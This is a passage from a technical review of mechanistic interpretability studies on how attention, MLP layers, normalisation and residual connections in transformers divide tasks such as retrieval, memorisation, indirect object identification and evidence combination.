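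| Memorising random pairs | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 99% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 91% | – | 91% | 93% |
| Wikipedia text (loss) | 2.78 | – | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Educational web text (loss) | 3.05 | – | 3.16 | 4.08 |

In the retrieval task, the prompt lists up to 30 key-value pairs and then repeats one key, and the model has to give that key's value. MixiT cannot search for the matching key because its mixing pattern ignores the text. Its 11% accuracy is no better than guessing, since picking a listed value at random would be right about 13% of the time. Fixed mixing was enough for judging whether a review is positive. It was also enough for addition, probably because the digits always occupy the same positions.

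More surprisingly, the Frozen-QK model retrieved the answer with an induction circuit. Random query and key matrices can support such a circuit because the embeddings, value matrices and MLP layers can learn to write vectors that the random matrices happen to match. Training can therefore still change where a head attends, even when its query and key matrices are frozen.

Dong and colleagues also proved that a single layer with random query and key matrices can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier tokens, provided the inputs are bounded. The proof shows that suitable weights exist for the other parts, but not that training will find them. Freezing the queries and keys raised the loss by 0.29 nats on Wikipedia and 0.11 on web text. These increases are much smaller than MixiT's 0.95 and 1.03, but they show that learned queries and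 keys still help with language modelling.

### Retrieval and memorisation

The memorisation test used 262,144 random pairs of keys and values, so the model could not infer any value from a rule. Freezing the MLP layers left retrieval intact but reduced memorisation to 19%. Fixing the attention pattern reduced retrieval to chance but left memorisation at 67%. This double dissociation does not fit a single process acting with unequal strength.

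Freezing the MLP layers also halves the number of trainable parameters, from 790,400 to 394,880, which could explain the result without any difference in function. Dong and colleagues therefore compared the information stored per trainable parameter. The standard model stored 2.98 bits, Frozen-QK 2.25, MixiT 2.18 and Frozen-MLP 1.13. Frozen-MLP would have recalled about 50% of the pairs, instead of 19%, if it had stored as much per parameter as the standard model. The smaller number of parameters therefore explains only part of the loss.

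Learned attention helps with memorisation too. Frozen-QK had only 8% fewer trainable parameters than the standard model but recalled 31% fewer pairs. Dong and colleagues conclude that MLP layers do most of the memorising and that attention contributes.

This is good evidence against interchangeability, but the architecture guarantees part of the retrieval result, because only attention can bring a value from one position to another. Each model also learned only one task, so the experiment doesn't show that a model that learned both would divide them between components in this way. The study reports no language-modelling loss for Frozen-MLP, so it cannot show which type of component matters more for ordinary text.

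Dong and colleagues' tests of depth show why failures need careful interpretation. An earlier model learned only its embedding and unembedding, with every layer in between left random. With two layers, it added ten-digit numbers perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 24% with eight layers and 23% with 16. MixiT, whose random mixing matrices include a correction that keeps the signal stable, stayed at 100%. In the earlier model, the vectors at different positions tended to become more alike with depth, a milder form of the rank collapse that occurs in pure attention. The failure therefore came at least partly from signal loss across the layers, rather than from the lack of a function that only trained layers can perform.

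### Folding the MLP layer into attention

In 2019, Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried to replace one component type with the other. Their all-attention model has no MLP layers. Each attention sublayer instead has extra keys and values, called persistent vectors, which are learned weights and stay the same for every text. A head assigns weights to the tokens and the persistent vectors with a single softmax:

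$$\mathrm{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}v_j+\sum_{n=1}^{N}b_{in}u_n,\qquad \sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}+\sum_{n=1}^{N}b_{in}=1$$

Here $v_j$ is the value at token $j$, $u_n$ is the value of persistent vector $n$, and $a_{ij}$ and $b_{in}$ are their attention weights. In the "river bank" example, the scores for the two tokens were 3 and 2. If we add the first neuron of the example MLP as a persistent vector, with key (1, 1) and value (0, 1), its score is 2. The weight on "river" then falls from 0.73 to 0.58, and the output changes from (2.46, 0.27) to about (1.94, 0.42). The head now retrieves from the context and from its learned parameters in the same step, but the two share a fixed total of attention weight.

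Sukhbaatar and colleagues reported that the model did as well as ordinary transformers of the time on standard language-modelling tests. This result goes beyond Huben and Morris's conversion by showing that training can find such a solution, not only that one exists.

The result gives only limited support for interchangeability, because the persistent vectors are MLP keys and values moved into the attention layer, with softmax instead of ReLU. The model shows that a transformer doesn't need a separate MLP sublayer, but unlike ordinary attention, it still has a learned memory that doesn't depend on the context. A stricter test would replace the MLP layers with ordinary attention heads that have the same number of parameters and no persistent vectors.

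### Two heads that divide one task

Training small models on a single task can show how few components and dimensions the task requires. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained models on a symbolic version of the task about Mary and John. Given "John Mary John" and a marker, the model should output "Mary", the name that appears only once. The models had no MLP layers or normalisation, and the residual stream had only eight dimensions.

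A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads, it was always right. The number of parameters was the same, because each of the two heads worked in half as many dimensions. Writing $c$ for the direction of the correct name and $w$ for that of the wrong one, the first head wrote mostly along their sum and the second mostly along their difference:

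$$(c+w)+(c-w)=2c$$

The first head copies both names from the start of the sequence, and the second favours the unrepeated name over the repeated one. The equation is idealised, because the second head also wrote partly along $c$ and along the sum.

This division of labour depends on position information. When Adhikari trained the same model without it, both heads attended mainly to the correct name, and accuracy was about 70%. Every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so the perfect score does not show whether the model can generalise.

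Adhikari suggests that broadly trained models such as GPT-2 small may have more complicated circuits for this task because they have to serve many tasks. The small model needs only two heads for its version of the task, but this doesn't mean that GPT-2 solves the task in the same way. The two heads run in parallel in one layer, so neither refines the other's output, and the model doesn't build up the answer over several layers.

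### Combining evidence in a single step

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, studied a task that seems better suited to gradual integration, because the model has to combine pieces of evidence. Each group of three tokens stands for a cause and its two effects, in random order. The cause is either positive or negative, and each effect matches it with probability $p$. If the model has seen only effects, it has to infer the cause. By Bayes' rule, each effect changes the log-odds of the cause by

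$$\lambda=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Two effects give $2\lambda$ if they agree and 0 if they disagree. With $p=0.8$, a positive cause is four times as likely as a negative one given one positive effect, and 16 times as likely given two.

The 45 trained models each had two layers, one head per layer and 4,051 parameters. There were three sets of symbols, with $p$ equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. For one set, the model was never trained to predict the cause from both effects, so it had to generalise from the other two sets. The models did much better than a random baseline on these cases, though their error was about ten times their overall average.

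Patching showed that only one attention layer mattered in each model, the first in 31 models and the second in 14. This layer and the residual connection around it averaged the vectors of the two tokens. Since the average of two agreeing effects is the same as either effect alone, the state after attention showed which value the evidence favoured, but not whether that evidence came from one effect or two.

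The final LayerNorm supplied most of the missing strength. The models encoded the identities of the three variables as vectors that sum to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third, and the state is shorter after two tokens than after one. LayerNorm divides the state by its spread $\sigma$, which is smaller for a shorter vector, so the evidence becomes larger. For the untrained combinations, $\sigma^2$ fell only 67% as much as for the trained ones, and the models underestimated the combined evidence.

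Mohammadpour and Franke then added evidence to the state directly after attention. The models' predictions for the cause and for the effect that had not yet appeared both changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires, so they use this evidence rather than merely contain it.

These models combine observations in one attention step and adjust the strength of the result in another, so a transformer can combine evidence without integrating it gradually. But the models had only two layers and at most two effects to combine, which left little room or need to work gradually. A large model may have to work out what its tokens mean before it can use them as evidence, and the evidence may be spread over a long text. Mohammadpour and Franke say their results do not transfer directly to large models. The architecture allows both gradual and non-gradual integration, so whether large models integrate information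 gradually has to be measured.

The roles also don't fit easily into a comparison of attention and MLP layers. Attention and the residual connection set the direction of the evidence, and most of its strength came from normalisation, which both accounts usually treat as a technical detail.

### Component roles during pre-training

A model's components may become more different or more alike during training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed the 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers of OLMo-7B through 40 training snapshots and the final model. They used Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes to trace the components' contributions on 160 facts, in sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa".

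They classified each component by the tokens to which it contributed. General components contributed throughout the sentence, while entity components contributed to subjects and answers. Relation components contributed to the answers for one relation, such as capital cities, and fact components contributed to a single answer. The rest were inactive.

The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423. General heads increased from 94 to 233, relation heads from 8 to 78 and fact heads from 11 to 99, so most active heads were general at first and specialised heads became common later. The specialised roles were less stable. From one snapshot to the next, a general head had a 95% chance of staying general, while a fact head had a 48% chance of keeping its role and a 29% chance of becoming inactive. Even the last snapshot before the final model had a set of fact heads that overlapped by only 0.2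 with the final set.

MLP layers developed differently. All 32 were active from the start, most of them in the general role. Many moved to relation roles once the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, but layers that specialised usually returned to the general role. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that MLP layers may be a stable part of the model that refines attention's output.

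The comparison between heads and MLP layers is uneven because their thresholds differed. A head counted as active in a role if it contributed to more than 10% of the relevant tokens, but an MLP layer had to contribute to more than 90%. An MLP layer could therefore leave the general role by dropping from 91% to 89%, while a head with the same figures would remain general. Hakimi and colleagues also acknowledge that MLP layers may look general because they are large units. Neurons inside a stable layer could change roles as often as heads do. The study shows that heads specialised during training, but it's weak evidence that MLP layers developed differently.

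### Learned residual connections

Two recent designs give the residual connection learned weights. One of them, *hyper-connections*, keeps several residual streams side by side and mixes them with learned matrices. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) disrupted individual streams and then restored them to see which the model needed. Some streams duplicated each other, some complemented each other, and some mattered more than others. Residual streams in the same model can therefore have different functions.

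The second design replaces the running sum with attention over depth. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, argue that a sum with equal weights makes the state grow with depth and dilutes each layer's contribution. If the embedding and 99 updates all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, for example, the state has length 10, so the next update of length 1 is only a tenth as long. In their design, each sublayer instead reads a weighted average of earlier outputs. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the formula as

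$$\hat h_l=\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{i\to l}\,s_i,\qquad \alpha_{i\to l}=\operatorname{softmax}_i\big(w_l^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(s_i)\big)$$

where $s_i$ is the embedding or the output of an earlier sublayer, and $w_l$ is a learned vector for sublayer $l$. RMSNorm is a version of LayerNorm that does not subtract the mean. The vector $w_l$ starts at zero, so all sources have equal weight at first. A cheaper version groups the sublayers into blocks and attends to one summary per block. *Attention Residuals* makes the residual path itself a lookup, in which the entries are depths instead of token positions or neurons.

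Chen and colleagues report that attention residuals give lower loss than standard residual connections at several model sizes. They also trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, and found improvements on every task they evaluated. *Meta-Attention* (2026) puts the advantage at the equivalent of 1.25 times the computing power. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) compares standard connections, hyper-connections, attention residuals and a combination of the last two at four sizes, from 2.2 to 17.4 billion parameters. The models at each size have matched architectures and the same amount of training text.

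Comparisons of this kind show which design learns better, but a lower loss doesn't establish the theory behind the design, as with YuriiFormer's momentum. Chen and colleagues found that attention residuals also made output vector lengths and gradients more even across layers, which could improve training even if no sublayer needed to choose its sources.

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested the mechanism directly in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and block attention residuals. The task was to retrieve a value from a list, with four possible answers. For each sublayer type, Javadov removed one group of sources and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. The table compares each source's average weight with the drop in the correct answer's log-probability after its removal:

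| Source | Weight in attention | Drop, attention | Weight in MLP | Drop, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Current block | 0.34 | 2.44 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| Last completed block | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.37 | 1.89 | 0.08 | −0.19 |

The MLP and attention sublayers differed in what they depended on, not only in how strongly. The MLP layers depended heavily on the embedding, while attention hardly depended on it, and almost all of the embedding's effect came from early MLP layers. Only attention depended on the older blocks, and most of that effect came from late attention layers.

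The weights poorly indicated importance. For MLP layers, the current block received more than twice as much weight as the embedding but had only a fifth as much effect. Weights over depth, like ordinary attention weights, therefore need to be checked with causal tests.

For comparison, Javadov ran an ordinary model of the same size through the same code, using a fixed rule for the weights. In this model, attention and MLP layers had identical weights, and removing the embedding had almost no effect. The redesigned model reached 54% accuracy and the ordinary one 56%, so models can perform about equally well while using depth in different ways.

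The evidence comes from one trained model of each kind and one artificial task. Early layers have few sources, so removing the embedding leaves them little to read. This may explain the size of the effect, but not why it appears in MLP layers and not in attention. It is also unclear how far the difference extends to ordinary transformers, where attention and MLP sublayers cannot weight earlier outputs separately. They can still read different directions of the shared stream, so a comparable test would need to remove the embedding's contribution from the input of each sublayer type in turn.
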